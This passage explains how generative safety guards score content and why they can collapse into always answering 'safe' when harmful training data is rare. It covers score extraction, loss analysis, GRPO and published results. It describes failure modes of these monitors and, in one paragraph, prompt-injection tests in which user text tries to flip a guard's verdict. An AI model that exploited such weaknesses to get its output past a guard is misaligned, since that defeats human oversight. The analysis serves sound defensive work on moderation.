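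Developers can train a guard to apply whatever policy is in the prompt by varying the policy during training. Inan and colleagues removed random categories that an example didn't violate. In other examples, they removed every violated category and changed the label to "safe". If the policy no longer includes criminal planning, the suggestion to steal a tiger counts as a safe response, and a guard that has only memorized that theft is harmful gets it wrong. They also shuffled the category numbers so that the guard couldn't memorize what O3 stands for. Relabeling examples increases the share of training data labeled "safe", though in this case the labels were close to half safe and half unsafe beforehand.

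A guard trained this way can score each category separately if the developer lists only one category at a time. Inan and colleagues also had success with entirely new policies, using descriptions either alone or with two to four examples per category.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to apply a policy supplied at run time. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the model's two sizes with the gpt-oss models they started from. In one test, the prompt contained several policies, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, and its starting model scored 32.5%. On two public moderation datasets, training raised F1 by only 2.5 to 4.2 points across the two sizes. The training therefore seems to help most when a guard has to apply several policies at once, although even the larger trained model got at least one policy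 wrong more than half the time.

### Reading a word or a score

The simplest way to use the answer is *greedy decoding*, in which the software always picks the most probable token. This gives the developer a word but no score, so if the word is "No", they can't tell whether "Yes" had a probability of 45% or 0.01%. As long as one of the two verdict words is the most probable token, greedy decoding is equivalent to a fixed threshold of 50%.

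The alternative is to compare the two verdict words directly. If *a* is the logit of "Yes" and *b* the logit of "No", the two-word softmax gives the score

*s* = *e*^*a* / (*e*^*a* + *e*^*b*).

In the Wi-Fi example, this is 78 / (78 + 17.4), or 0.82. The developer can now choose any threshold. If an exchange had a 20% chance of being harmful, a generative guard trained without weights would answer "No", but it would flag the exchange if the threshold were 0.037, which is equivalent to using inverse-frequency weights in the running example.

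Results from Padhi and colleagues suggest that a guard's generated word can lose much of the information in its scores. They tested the largest ShieldGemma model on ToxicChat prompts, 12.7% of which were harmful. The model's scores ranked the prompts fairly well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.88. But when they used the generated word as the verdict, F1 was only 0.18, below the 0.23 that a guard would get by flagging every prompt.

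Google reports an F1 of 0.73 for the same model on ToxicChat. Google took the highest score across all its harm types and used the threshold that gave the best F1, while Padhi and colleagues used only the rule on dangerous content. The narrower policy probably explains part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, because the ROC-AUC of 0.88 comes from the same policy.

Some developers adjust the basic formula. If *P* and *Q* are the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", ShieldGemma's score is

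(*P*^(1/*T*) + *α*) / (*P*^(1/*T*) + *Q*^(1/*T*) + 2*α*).

A *temperature* *T* above 1 moves scores towards 0.5. The constant *α* matters when neither word is likely. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.02% and "No" 0.01%, the two-word score is 0.67, even though the model would almost certainly have written something else. Setting *α* to 0.01 lowers the score to 0.50. For the main results, Google set *α* to 0 and *T* to 1, which gives the plain two-word softmax.

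Granite Guardian adds up the probabilities of different spellings, such as "Yes" and "yes", among the 20 most probable tokens. If no spelling of "Yes" is among them, the score is zero, and the developer can't rank the exchanges that tie at zero. Padhi and colleagues note that the sum can run over the entire vocabulary instead, which would remove these ties.

With longer formats, the score has to come from the verdict token's position. Qwen3Guard's reply always begins with "Safety:", so its verdict token comes after that. Its three labels also create a problem for greedy decoding. If "Safe" has a probability of 40% and "Controversial" and "Unsafe" have 30% each, the model generates "Safe". Even strict mode then lets the text through, although the two labels it flags have a combined probability of 60%. Applying a threshold to the sum of those two probabilities would avoid this.

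A developer may also lose the score because of the software around the guard. Mozilla.ai publishes a library that runs many guards through one interface. According to its documentation, the library returns no score for *Llama Guard* or *WildGuard*. The models still compute the logits, but a developer who relies on the library's standard output can't change the threshold.

### Why the two-word score is a linear classifier

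The vocabulary head computes a token's logit as the *dot product* of the token's *output vector* (its row in the head's matrix) and the final hidden state. That means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. Let **h** be the final hidden state, **u** the output vector of "Yes" and **v** the output vector of "No". Then *a* = **u**·**h** and *b* = **v**·**h**. Dividing the top and bottom of the two-word softmax by *e*^*a* gives

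*s* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*a* − *b*))), where *a* − *b* = (**u** − **v**)·**h**.

The log of the odds is therefore a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, with weights **u** − **v**, the difference between the two output vectors. A classification head with one logit and the same weights would give the same score. Other tokens' output vectors do not affect the score. At a threshold *t*, the guard flags an exchange when (**u** − **v**)·**h** exceeds ln(*t* / (1 − *t*)).

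In general, a fully fine-tuned generative guard can draw the same boundaries between harmful and harmless exchanges as a classification head on the same model. The match is only approximate for some guards. Gemma 2, the family behind ShieldGemma, compresses large logits before softmax, and Granite Guardian's sum over several spellings isn't a single weighted sum. If a guard and a head perform differently, the difference has to come from where training starts, what the input contains or how training proceeds.

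The generative guard starts with an advantage over a randomly initialized classification head. During pretraining, the model has processed a lot of text in which "Yes" and "No" answer questions, so the difference between the two words' output vectors can be useful before any fine-tuning. A developer can give a classification head the same advantage by copying the two vectors into it, as Rios and colleagues do. Before the first training step, the new head's probabilities are then identical to the guard's two-word scores for the same prompt.

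In many models, the output vectors are also the starting vectors for incoming tokens. Rios and colleagues keep the copied vectors separate, so adjusting the head doesn't change the starting vector for the word "Yes" in a text.

Padhi and colleagues got better guards when they started from a model trained to follow instructions than from one trained only on general text. They suggest that safety training had already given the instruction-following model different internal states for desirable and undesirable text, which would also help a classification head.

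A generative guard also always receives a question, and often a policy, along with the exchange, while many classification heads receive only the exchange. But a developer can give a classification head the same question and policy.

The two designs may also differ in which weights training can change. Developers who use LoRA usually leave the vocabulary head fixed, so training has to change the hidden states to line up with **u** − **v**. With a new classification head, training can also change the head's weight vector.

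### What the fine-tuning loss covers

Developers fine-tune a generative guard by giving it the filled-in template followed by the correct reply. The loss is the cross-entropy summed over the reply's tokens, each predicted from the template and the correct tokens before it. Developers usually leave the template's tokens out of the loss because hundreds of tokens from the exchange would otherwise outweigh the one token that gives the verdict.

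At the verdict token, this loss covers the whole vocabulary, while a classification head's loss covers only two classes. If the correct answer is "Yes", and *P* and *Q* are again the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", the loss splits into two parts:

−ln *P* = −ln(*P* + *Q*) − ln(*P* / (*P* + *Q*)).

The first part penalizes the model for giving probability to words that aren't verdicts. The second is the ordinary two-class cross-entropy of the two-word score. With *P* at 30% and *Q* at 60%, the loss is 1.204, of which 0.105 comes from the first part and 1.099 from the second.

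Once the model has learned to answer only "Yes" or "No", the first part of the loss is close to zero. From then on, the verdict token has the same loss as an unweighted classification head. The best constant answer is also the same, a 3.66% probability of "Yes" in the running example.

ShieldGemma's replies contain only the verdict, but other guards also train on text that comes after it. In Llama Guard's format, a safe reply has about two tokens ("safe" and an end marker), while an unsafe reply has about five because it includes a category code. During training, the model predicts that code with the correct verdict already in its input. The code's tokens therefore train the model to name categories and affect the verdict only indirectly, because both predictions use the same weights.

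The extra tokens in unsafe replies can change the balance between the classes, depending on how the software averages the loss. If it averages over all reply tokens in a large batch, safe and unsafe verdicts count equally. If it averages within each example first, the verdict token counts for a fifth of the average in an unsafe example and half in a safe one, which is like giving the harmful class a weight of 0.4. If unsafe replies also included an explanation and had about 50 tokens in total, that weight would fall to 0.04. Developers can avoid this by computing the loss on the verdict token alone or by giving that token its own weight.

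### What the design gains and costs

With a generative guard, a developer can start without labeled examples and change the policy by editing text. OpenAI gives the example of a video game forum that wants to find posts about cheating. If the forum used a classification head that was never given the policy, it would have to label posts and train the head on them, then repeat both steps whenever the rules changed. OpenAI says it can update the policy of Safety Reasoner, a similar internal tool, faster than it could retrain a classifier.

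This flexibility takes more computation. A policy in the prompt makes every input longer, and a guard that checks one rule at a time needs a forward pass for each rule. Checking more rules also produces more false flags. If six rules each wrongly flag 1% of harmless exchanges, and their errors are independent, the system wrongly flags 5.9% of those exchanges.

Guards that reason are slower still. In some launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total computation for safety reasoning. In fields such as biology, it first uses small classifiers to select the content that its reasoning guard, Safety Reasoner, should check.

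Software also has to extract the verdict from the generated text. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, uses pattern matching to extract the labels from Qwen3Guard's replies. When this step fails, the outcome depends on the software's default, which users may never notice. Mozilla.ai's library treats an exchange as safe unless Llama Guard's reply contains the word "unsafe", so an empty or garbled reply lets the exchange through. For WildGuard, the same library blocks the exchange if it can't find the verdict.

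The wording of the prompt can also affect the verdict. When Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 as a comparison, they tried several prompts and kept the one that worked best. Rewording the prompt changes the hidden state and can shift all the scores, so a threshold that worked with one template may be wrong for another.

A badly phrased criterion can reverse the verdict. Granite Guardian 4.1 answers "yes" when the text meets the criterion, and Mozilla.ai's page on *GraniteGuardian* tells developers to phrase criteria as violations. If someone enters "the text is safe" as the criterion, the library blocks safe texts and lets harmful ones through.

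The exchange is also in the same prompt as the guard's instructions, so a user can write text meant to change the verdict. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make its models say "access granted" against the system's instructions. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model passed 73% of these tests and the smaller one 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the models they started from. Training a model to apply policies therefore doesn't necessarily make it better at ignoring instructions from users, though these were chat tests and don't measure how often such an attack would change a moderation verdict.

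## Why can a generative guard trained on mostly harmless examples stop flagging anything?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a generative guard on the running example's 10,000 exchanges. The correct reply is "safe" for 9,634 of them and "unsafe" for 366. The loss falls quickly, accuracy on new exchanges reaches 96%, and the guard answers "safe" every time. This can happen without any bug in the code. Training first teaches the guard how common harm is, and harm is so rare that "safe" then becomes the more probable word for every exchange. Whether the guard gets past this point depends mainly on how clearly its hidden states separate the two classes and how long it trains.

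### The base rate comes first

A guard that assigns every exchange a 50% probability of harm has an average loss of 0.693. Lowering that probability to 3.66% for every exchange reduces the loss to 0.157, so the guard can remove 77% of its loss while still giving every exchange the same probability.

The first training step already points in this direction. At a probability of 50%, the slope of the loss is 0.5 for a harmless exchange and −0.5 for a harmful one, so the average slope is

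(9,634 × 0.5 − 366 × 0.5) / 10,000 = 0.463.

Training moves the logit against the slope, which here means towards "safe". In a balanced training set, the two groups would cancel out.

The push towards telling the classes apart is much weaker. Take a simplified guard in which training changes only the weights that turn the final hidden state into a logit. Let **m** be the average hidden state over all exchanges, and let **d** be the average for harmful exchanges minus the average for harmless ones. The first step then changes the weights in proportion to

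−0.463 **m** + 0.0353 **d**.

The **m** term lowers the logit of nearly every exchange, because all the prompts end with the same template text and their final hidden states have a lot in common. The **d** term raises the logits of harmful exchanges relative to those of harmless ones. Its factor, 0.0353, is the share of harmful exchanges times the share of harmless ones. If **m** and **d** are at right angles and equally long, the step lowers the average logit 13 times as much as it widens the gap between the classes. If **m** is five times as long as **d**, that ratio rises to more than 300. With a balanced training set, the **m** term would disappear and the factor for **d** would be 0.25, seven times as large.

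Experiments with other networks support this order. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) trained simple linear networks and small image classifiers. The networks first learned to give every input the same output, the one that fit best overall, and only later began to distinguish between inputs. The researchers proved that this must happen in deep linear networks with bias terms (adjustable constants that don't depend on the input). The vocabulary heads of language models usually have no bias terms, but the same early phase appeared without them when the inputs resembled one another, as a guard's prompts do. Most of the experiments used a squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy, though some were repeated with other losses. Human volunteers who learned a similar task over three days also relied on the base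 rate at first.

The networks in these experiments got past this stage, and a guard can too. Once it gives every exchange a 3.66% probability of harm, the slope is 0.037 for each harmless exchange and −0.963 for each harmful one. The 366 harmful exchanges then account for half of the total push, and the **m** term disappears. If the hidden states contain a usable difference between the classes, the guard will learn it with further training.

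But the developer may not train that long. One pass through 10,000 exchanges in batches of 32 takes only 313 steps. The loss drops steeply and then flattens, so training looks finished even though the guard has learned only what share of the examples are harmful.

### When "safe" is always the more probable word

A guard that has learned to tell the classes apart can still answer "safe" every time. Once the guard gives probability only to "safe" and "unsafe", greedy decoding produces "unsafe" only if its probability is above 50%. Before the guard processes any content, the odds of harm in the running example are 366 to 9,634, or 1 to 26.3. A feature of the exchange multiplies these odds by the share of harmful exchanges with that feature divided by the share of harmless ones with it. This ratio has to exceed 26.3 for the probability of "unsafe" to pass 50%.

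This condition is hard to meet. The running example's guard flags 80% of harmful exchanges and 5% of harmless ones, a ratio of 16. Suppose a second, generative guard learns exactly this distinction and fits the probabilities perfectly. It gives the 775 exchanges that the first guard flags a 38% probability of harm and the other 9,225 a probability of 0.8%. Its loss is 0.094, better than the 0.157 of the constant answer, and its ROC-AUC is about 0.88. But 38% is less than 50%, so it answers "safe" to all 10,000 exchanges.

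Not flagging the suspicious group is correct by the standard this guard was trained on, because flagging it would cause more errors than it prevented. The condition for flagging also gets harder to meet as harmful examples get rarer. At a prevalence of 0.05%, the ratio has to exceed 1,999.

### Two guards with the same output

A developer who looks only at the generated words can't tell this guard from one that has learned only the base rate. The table shows invented scores on five exchanges for guard A, which ranks them well, and guard B, which has lost its ranking.

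| Exchange | Label | Score of guard A | Score of guard B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps for getting into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Harmful | 0.41 | 0.036 |
| A threatening letter to a former partner | Harmful | 0.22 | 0.038 |
| An explanation of how Wi-Fi encryption works | Harmless | 0.06 | 0.037 |
| A refusal to write a threatening letter | Harmless | 0.03 | 0.035 |
| A recipe for lentil soup | Harmless | 0.002 | 0.039 |

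Both guards answer "safe" for all five exchanges. With a threshold of 0.1, guard A would flag only the two harmful exchanges, but no threshold would do this for guard B. Guard B scores the harmful exchange higher in three of the six pairs of a harmful and a harmless exchange, which is what random scores would do on average. Lowering its threshold to 0.0365 would flag one harmful exchange and two harmless ones, including the one about soup.

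Guard B's scores are all close together, but that alone doesn't mean it fails to rank harmful exchanges above harmless ones. If the harmful exchanges had scored 0.0381 and 0.0382 and all the harmless ones below 0.038, a threshold of 0.038 would have separated them perfectly.

Guard B can appear to work if the software picks words at random according to their probabilities instead of using greedy decoding. It would then answer "unsafe" to about 366 of the 10,000 exchanges, which matches the number of harmful exchanges, but only about 13 of the ones it flagged would be harmful.

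Real classifiers have shown signs of both states. The largest ShieldGemma model, with a ROC-AUC of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.18 on ToxicChat, resembles guard A. *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which MedAlpaca 7B, a medical language model, was fine-tuned to give its verdict as text. Its AUC of 0.66 shows that its scores contained some information, but its F1 was only 0.06. With a classification head, the same model reached an AUC of 0.92 and an F1 of 0.82. The researchers suspect a problem with how the text was split into tokens, so this isn't evidence about imbalance. The other five models they fine-tuned to answer in text all had an F1 of at least 0.79.

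*Large Language Models are Good Relational Learners* (2025) provides a closer parallel to Guard B. The researchers fine-tuned language models to make predictions from databases. In one task, 3.87% of the training examples were positive, almost the same share as in the running example. In two others, the share was 5% and 12%. The researchers found that on tasks like these, the models usually reached very high accuracy but a low ROC-AUC. They attributed this to the models' large number of parameters relative to such data, and switched to focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already classifies confidently.

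### When the verdict is a small part of the loss

The calculations so far cover only the verdict token. A generative guard often trains on other tokens too, and the loss on every token updates the same weights.

This hardly matters when replies are as short as Llama Guard's. The 10,000 replies would contain about 21,000 tokens, of which only 366 would be the verdict "unsafe", but most of the others are easy to predict. The model soon predicts the end marker almost perfectly, and a token with a loss near zero has almost no effect on the weights.

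The loss on explanations stays high because no guard can predict their exact wording. Suppose each reply consists of a verdict and 49 tokens of explanation, with an average loss of 1 per explanation token. A guard that has learned only the base rate has a total loss of 49.157 per reply, or 0.983 per token. If its verdicts became perfect, the loss per token would fall only to 0.980, which a developer watching the average would barely notice. Choosing the version with the lowest validation loss would in effect select the one that best predicts the wording of the explanations.

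The problem is worse if a wrong software setting includes the prompt in the loss. At 700 prompt tokens per example, the loss would cover about seven million tokens besides the 366 "unsafe" verdicts.

Training on computer code has produced a similar effect. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning with a version that gives each class of token its own share of the loss. Programming keywords made up about 1% of the tokens, and the original models' loss on them was about ten times as high as on the other classes. The two methods performed about equally when averaged over all tokens. When each class counted equally, the balanced version was 19.2% better for one of the models, with by far the largest gain on keywords. So the average loss can hide a large difference on rare tokens, although a verdict token at a fixed position is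 probably easier to learn than keywords scattered through a program.

It is unclear whether dilution has ever made a guard stop flagging. Longer replies don't always make a guard worse. Alderete and colleagues got better verdicts when they trained a guard to add a reason, though most of the prompts in their training data were unsafe.

### The word the model already prefers

A pretrained model rarely starts with a probability of exactly 50% for "unsafe". If it starts at 10%, its logit is −2.2 and has to fall by only 1.1 to reach the base rate's −3.27. If it starts at 90%, the logit has to fall by 5.5. Cross-entropy has the same optimum in both cases, so the starting probability affects how soon a guard stops flagging, and it matters most if training is short.

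The preference can be for either answer. *Optimizing Class-Level Probability Reweighting Coefficients for Equitable Prompting Accuracy* (2024) tested language models on classifying interactions between drugs. The correct answer was "Negative" for about 90% of the examples, but ChatGPT and Meta's Llama-2-13B both gave that answer far too rarely. An untrained guard with a similar bias would flag too much.

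Existing guards can also have this bias. The results that Mishra and colleagues report for Llama Guard 3 before fine-tuning imply that it flagged about 9% of their test exchanges, although only 3.56% of the test exchanges were harmful. Most of its flags were wrong, and it still missed more than half of the harmful exchanges. A developer who fine-tunes such a guard on realistic data wants it to flag less, so a drop in flags may at first look like progress.

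Before fine-tuning, both verdict words may be unlikely. Alderete and colleagues point out that a pretrained model spreads its probability across many equivalent answers; theirs had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Suppose "safe" and "unsafe" each start at 2%, and "safe" is correct in 96.3% of the examples. The slope of the loss with respect to a word's logit is the word's average probability minus the share of examples in which it is correct. That is 0.02 − 0.963 = −0.943 for "safe" and 0.02 − 0.037 = −0.017 for "unsafe", so training at first raises the logit of "safe" about 57 times as strongly. The guard learns to answer with a verdict word mostly from examples where that word is "safe".

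### Classification heads can collapse too

All of this also applies to a classification head, except the effects of other reply tokens and of the initial vocabulary. An unweighted head has the same best constant answer as a generative guard, and software that reports the class with the higher logit applies the same 50% threshold as greedy decoding.

A classification head collapsed in the same way in *An Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Transformer Framework for Health Misinformation Verification* (2026). The researchers fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, an encoder, to check health claims. After a few epochs, it assigned every validation and test example to the most common class with high confidence, which they attribute to a very small, unbalanced dataset. Giving the model retrieved evidence about the claims left its errors exactly the same.

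Changing the loss doesn't always help a classification head. In *Subjective Multi-Bias Detection with Large Language Models* (2026), researchers put a small classification network on a LLaMA model to detect three types of bias in sentences. They tried focal loss and another loss designed for unbalanced data, but the model still misclassified many examples of the rare classes. They then trained a separate classifier for each type of bias, which they say dealt with the imbalance.

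*Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) offers a theory of how heads fail, based on an idealized network whose hidden states can take any value up to a size limit. When the common classes outnumber the rare ones by more than a certain ratio, the head's weight vectors for all the rare classes become identical, so it can no longer tell those classes apart. This is called *minority collapse*. *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023) extends the argument to classes missing from the fine-tuning data. The theory applies to a head that sorts harm into several rare categories, but it has little relevance to a plain harmful-or-harmless guard, which has only one rare class.

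A later paper, *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024), does cover two classes. It shows that in the best solution of a similar idealized network, a class with too few examples gets a hidden state of zero. The limit is *N*² × *K* / (*K* − 1) × *λ* × *μ* examples, where *N* is the total number of examples, *K* the number of classes, and *λ* and *μ* the strengths of the penalties on large weights and large hidden states. If 366 of 10,000 exchanges are harmful, the harmful class falls within this limit when *λ* × *μ* is at least 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, for example when both are 0.00135. The network then has no features that mark an exchange as harmful, and training longer doesn't help because this is the optimum. Real guards have no direct penalty on their hidden states, so the exact number isn't a reliable guide for them.

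In practice, this failure is still easier to avoid with a classification head. Common training software for classifiers accepts class weights, which can make the rare harmful examples count for more, and the finished classifier returns a score, so developers can adjust the threshold for flagging. Standard code for fine-tuning a model to generate text counts every reply token equally, and the finished guard returns a word. A developer who accepts those defaults therefore doesn't correct for the rarity of harmful examples during training and has no threshold to adjust afterwards.

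### How often does it happen when harm is rare but present?

It is hard to find published reports of a generative guard that stopped flagging after training on data with a small share of harmful examples, so the support for this explanation is indirect. Experiments show that networks learn the base rate first, but those experiments didn't use guards. The effect of greedy decoding follows from simple arithmetic. Other reply tokens and an initial preference for "safe" may also contribute to collapse, but those claims are derived by reasoning, and nobody seems to have tested them on a guard.

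The problem may go unreported partly because developers balance their data before training, so their guards would not show it. *DT-Guard* (2026), for example, started with 1.12 million examples and kept about 812,000, chosen so that 55% were safe, 39% unsafe and 6% borderline.

Mishra and colleagues come closest to reporting this failure directly. They fine-tuned five classifiers on data in which about 3.7% of exchanges were harmful, and state that "plain fine-tuning does not work well under this imbalance". For each classifier, they compared standard cross-entropy with five alternatives and kept the one with the highest recall on validation data. For the generative guards Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, they kept a weighted loss and oversampling, which repeats harmful examples, respectively. The paper doesn't give either guard's results with standard cross-entropy, so that training may have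 made them stop flagging or may have worked only slightly worse. Mishra and colleagues also chose each classifier's threshold on validation data, which would have repaired a guard that still scored harmful exchanges above harmless ones.

Standard cross-entropy worked best for one classifier, a DeBERTa encoder already trained to detect prompt injections (instructions hidden in text to hijack a model). After fine-tuning with this unweighted loss, it caught 76% of the harmful test exchanges, with 64% precision and an AUPRC of 0.68. Training on data that is only 3.7% harmful therefore doesn't have to ruin a guard's ability to rank harmful exchanges above harmless ones.

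#### A guard that kept flagging

A generative guard trained on unbalanced data can also work well with its ordinary verdict word. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 prompts from Taiwan, of which 7.18% were unsafe. They trained for about one epoch (roughly 500 steps). Recall rose from 56% to 94%, and the false positive rate fell from 2.6% to 0.2%. For comparison, they also trained a version on a balanced set of 2,336 prompts.

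| Training data | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.18% unsafe, 16,267 prompts | 94.0% | 99.2% | 0.2% | 0.970 |
| 50% unsafe, 2,336 prompts | 96.2% | 96.2% | 0.9% | 0.950 |

The unbalanced data made the guard slightly less likely to flag, as the theory predicts, but its ranking was no worse. The larger number of harmless examples may even have helped, though the two training sets differed in size as well as balance.

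Several things made collapse less likely here. The model was already a guard before fine-tuning, and the training set had nearly 1,200 unsafe prompts. When 7.18% of prompts are unsafe, a feature has to be about 13 times as common in unsafe prompts as in safe ones to bring the probability that a prompt is unsafe above 50%. The way Chu and colleagues built the dataset probably produced many such features. They took the safe prompts from those that automated tools had rated low in toxicity. They found unsafe prompts among those rated higher or generated them with another model. Harmless prompts that look harmful, which are the hardest for a guard, were therefore probably scarcer than in real traffic. The test prompts came from the same pool as the training prompts.

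#### A model that got worse on rare classes

The clearest experiments on suppression come from image classification. In *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning*, Ben Baruch, Biham and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models (VLMs) to write the name of what a picture shows, using ordinary next-token cross-entropy. Each dataset had ten frequent and ten rare classes, and most of the rare classes looked similar to a frequent one.

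Accuracy on frequent classes rose to almost 100% within the first epoch. Accuracy on rare classes fell below its level before fine-tuning and stayed there. The fall was larger when the imbalance was greater or the classes looked more alike. For birds and aircraft, recall on the rare classes had collapsed by the time the imbalance reached roughly 30 to 1, close to the running example's 26 to 1. For dishes, which are easier to tell apart, most of the recall remained even beyond 100 to 1.

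The model hadn't lost the ability to recognize the rare classes. Ben Baruch and colleagues split each layer's computation into the part the original model would have done and the part fine-tuning had added. When they removed the added part, recall rose from 34% to 78% on rare aircraft and from 68% to 89% on rare dishes. A guard that stops flagging might likewise retain most of its earlier ability. But these experiments measured which class the model chose, so they don't show how much recall a threshold change alone would have recovered.

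The comparison is only rough, even though the ratios are similar. The bird dataset had at most 29 training images per class, so a ratio of 30 to 1 leaves about one image of each rare bird. The running example has 366 harmful exchanges, which give a guard far more to learn from.

### Fine-tuning without any harmful examples

If every training example has the label "safe", nothing stops the logit for "harmful" from falling. The slope of the loss with respect to that logit equals the guard's current probability of harm, which is always positive, so each step pushes towards "safe", though the push weakens as the probability falls. The loss approaches zero whether or not the guard still ranks harmful content above harmless content. A good ranking could survive if all the logits fell together, but the training does nothing to preserve it.

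Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three generative guards on 2,000 examples, all harmless, from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with suitable answers. They trained with LoRA for three epochs, or about 190 steps. The examples contained no verdicts, so during this fine-tuning the guards practised answering instructions like a chatbot and were not trained to answer "safe".

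Hossain and colleagues tested the guards on 20 harmful prompts and used a keyword search to classify each output as a refusal, compliance (providing harmful content), or ambiguous (neither). They also tested a remedy they call FW-SSR.

| Guard | Output | Original | After fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with FW-SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 (2B) | Refusal | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| | Ambiguous | 15% | 100% | 20% |
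| WildGuard | Refusal | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| | Ambiguous | 65% | 90% | 80% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Refusal | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| | Ambiguous | 90% | 75% | 65% |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on harmless data can completely destroy a guard's safety behaviour, as happened to Granite Guardian. WildGuard also got worse, but Llama Guard went from refusing one prompt to refusing three.

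Hossain and colleagues describe Granite Guardian's ambiguous outputs as incoherent and off topic, so the failed guards apparently gave no usable verdict instead of answering "safe". In the collapse derived above, the guard gives well-formed verdicts, but they are always the same. The practical result can still be identical, because some software treats any reply without the word "unsafe" as safe.

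However, the keyword test is a poor measure of what a guard does, because a guard gives verdicts and doesn't need to refuse anything. The test counted 90% of the original Llama Guard 3's outputs as ambiguous even though that guard works, so the keywords evidently missed many normal verdicts. It might also have counted a plain "No" from Granite Guardian, which means no risk was found, as ambiguous. The test therefore can't show how recall changed.

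Granite Guardian's internal measurements are also strange. After fine-tuning, the distance between its average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts fell from 12.19 to 0.00. The similarity between its hidden states before and after fine-tuning was 0.00 on two different measures, where 1 means unchanged. It would be surprising if 190 gentle training steps made harmful and harmless prompts exactly indistinguishable. These measurements would all be zero if the hidden states themselves had become zero, for instance through a numerical error. That would also explain the incoherent output, and the content of the training data would not be the cause. Repeating the run with another random seed and a different number format would help settle whether this happened.

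WildGuard refused seven prompts before fine-tuning and one afterward, but a measure of how well its hidden states separated harmful from harmless prompts rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01. Fine-tuning apparently preserved the guard's information about which prompts were harmful but changed how the guard used it to generate answers.

FW-SSR (Fisher-Weighted Safety Subspace Regularization) is meant to preserve this information during fine-tuning. Before training, the developer runs 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts through the original guard. In the hidden states of each chosen layer, the developer then finds 32 directions that capture most of the variation, with extra emphasis on the difference between the two groups. The training loss includes a penalty for moving the hidden states along these directions. The penalty is larger for directions in which the hidden states have large values, and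 it grows when training on the new task conflicts with it.

With FW-SSR, Granite Guardian refused 15 of the 20 prompts, compared with 17 originally. In a separate test on four collections of harmful prompts, Llama Guard 3 classified WildGuard's output as harmful 9.2% of the time for the original guard, 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.6% with FW-SSR. These figures describe text that WildGuard wrote when used as a chatbot, so they don't show whether it became better at flagging. FW-SSR also needs harmful prompts, which a developer could instead add to the training data with the correct verdict. Hossain and colleagues didn't compare FW-SSR with that simpler option.

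## What happens when the guard is trained by reinforcement learning or reasons before answering?

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a correct reply that the developer supplies. In *reinforcement learning*, the guard generates its own replies, a program gives each one a reward, and training raises the probability of the replies with higher rewards. The simplest reward for a guard is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. This suits guards that reason before the verdict, because the developer has to supply only the correct label, not the reasoning behind it. But when harm is rare, a guard that never flags can often get a higher total reward than one that flags with some mistakes.

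### When never flagging earns more

Let *π* be the prevalence, *t* the guard's recall and *f* its false positive rate. The guard's average reward is

*πt* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *f*),

and a guard that never flags earns 1 − *π*. The first amount is larger only if *πt* exceeds (1 − *π*)*f*, which means

*t* / *f* > (1 − *π*) / *π*.

In the running example, the right side is 9,634 / 366, or about 26.3. The guard with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate has a ratio of only 16, so it earns an average reward of 0.945, against 0.963 for never flagging. These rewards equal the two accuracies from the start of the example, but now training maximizes accuracy directly.

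Cross-entropy training can also produce a guard that always answers "safe", but it usually leaves more information in the scores. Suppose a share *p* of exchanges of a certain kind are harmful, and the guard answers "unsafe" to them with probability *q*. Under reinforcement learning, the expected reward is *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*). This is a straight line in *q*, so the best *q* is 1 if *p* is above 50% and 0 if it is below, whereas with cross-entropy the best *q* is *p*.

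Cross-entropy would give the running example's 775 suspicious exchanges a score of 0.38, so a threshold below that would flag them. The accuracy reward pushes their score towards 0, as it does for harmless exchanges such as lentil soup recipes. The push is weaker for the suspicious exchanges, so they may still score higher than the harmless ones, but by a smaller margin.

### When all the sampled answers agree

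Many developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each exchange, the guard samples a group of answers, often eight. Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. It also limits the size of each change and usually penalizes drifting far from the starting model.

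If all eight answers are "safe", they earn the same reward and every advantage is zero. This doesn't matter when "safe" is correct, but when the exchange is harmful, training does nothing to correct the guard's mistake.

How often a group contains both answers depends on how likely the guard is to answer "unsafe". If that probability is 3.66% for every exchange, about 26% of groups are mixed. One pass through the 10,000 exchanges then gives about 94 mixed groups on harmful exchanges and 2,485 on harmless ones. The mixed groups on harmless exchanges push the guard towards "safe" and outnumber those on harmful exchanges 26 to 1. Under cross-entropy, the pushes would balance at this probability. With GRPO and a plain accuracy reward, the guard keeps moving towards "safe" unless it finds features that indicate an exchange is more likely harmful than not.

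The less likely the guard is to flag harmful content, the harder it is for reinforcement learning to correct it. When the probability of flagging is 0.1%, only about three of the 366 harmful exchanges produce a mixed group, with both flagging and non-flagging answers, in each pass. Cross-entropy, by contrast, has its largest slope on these confident misses.

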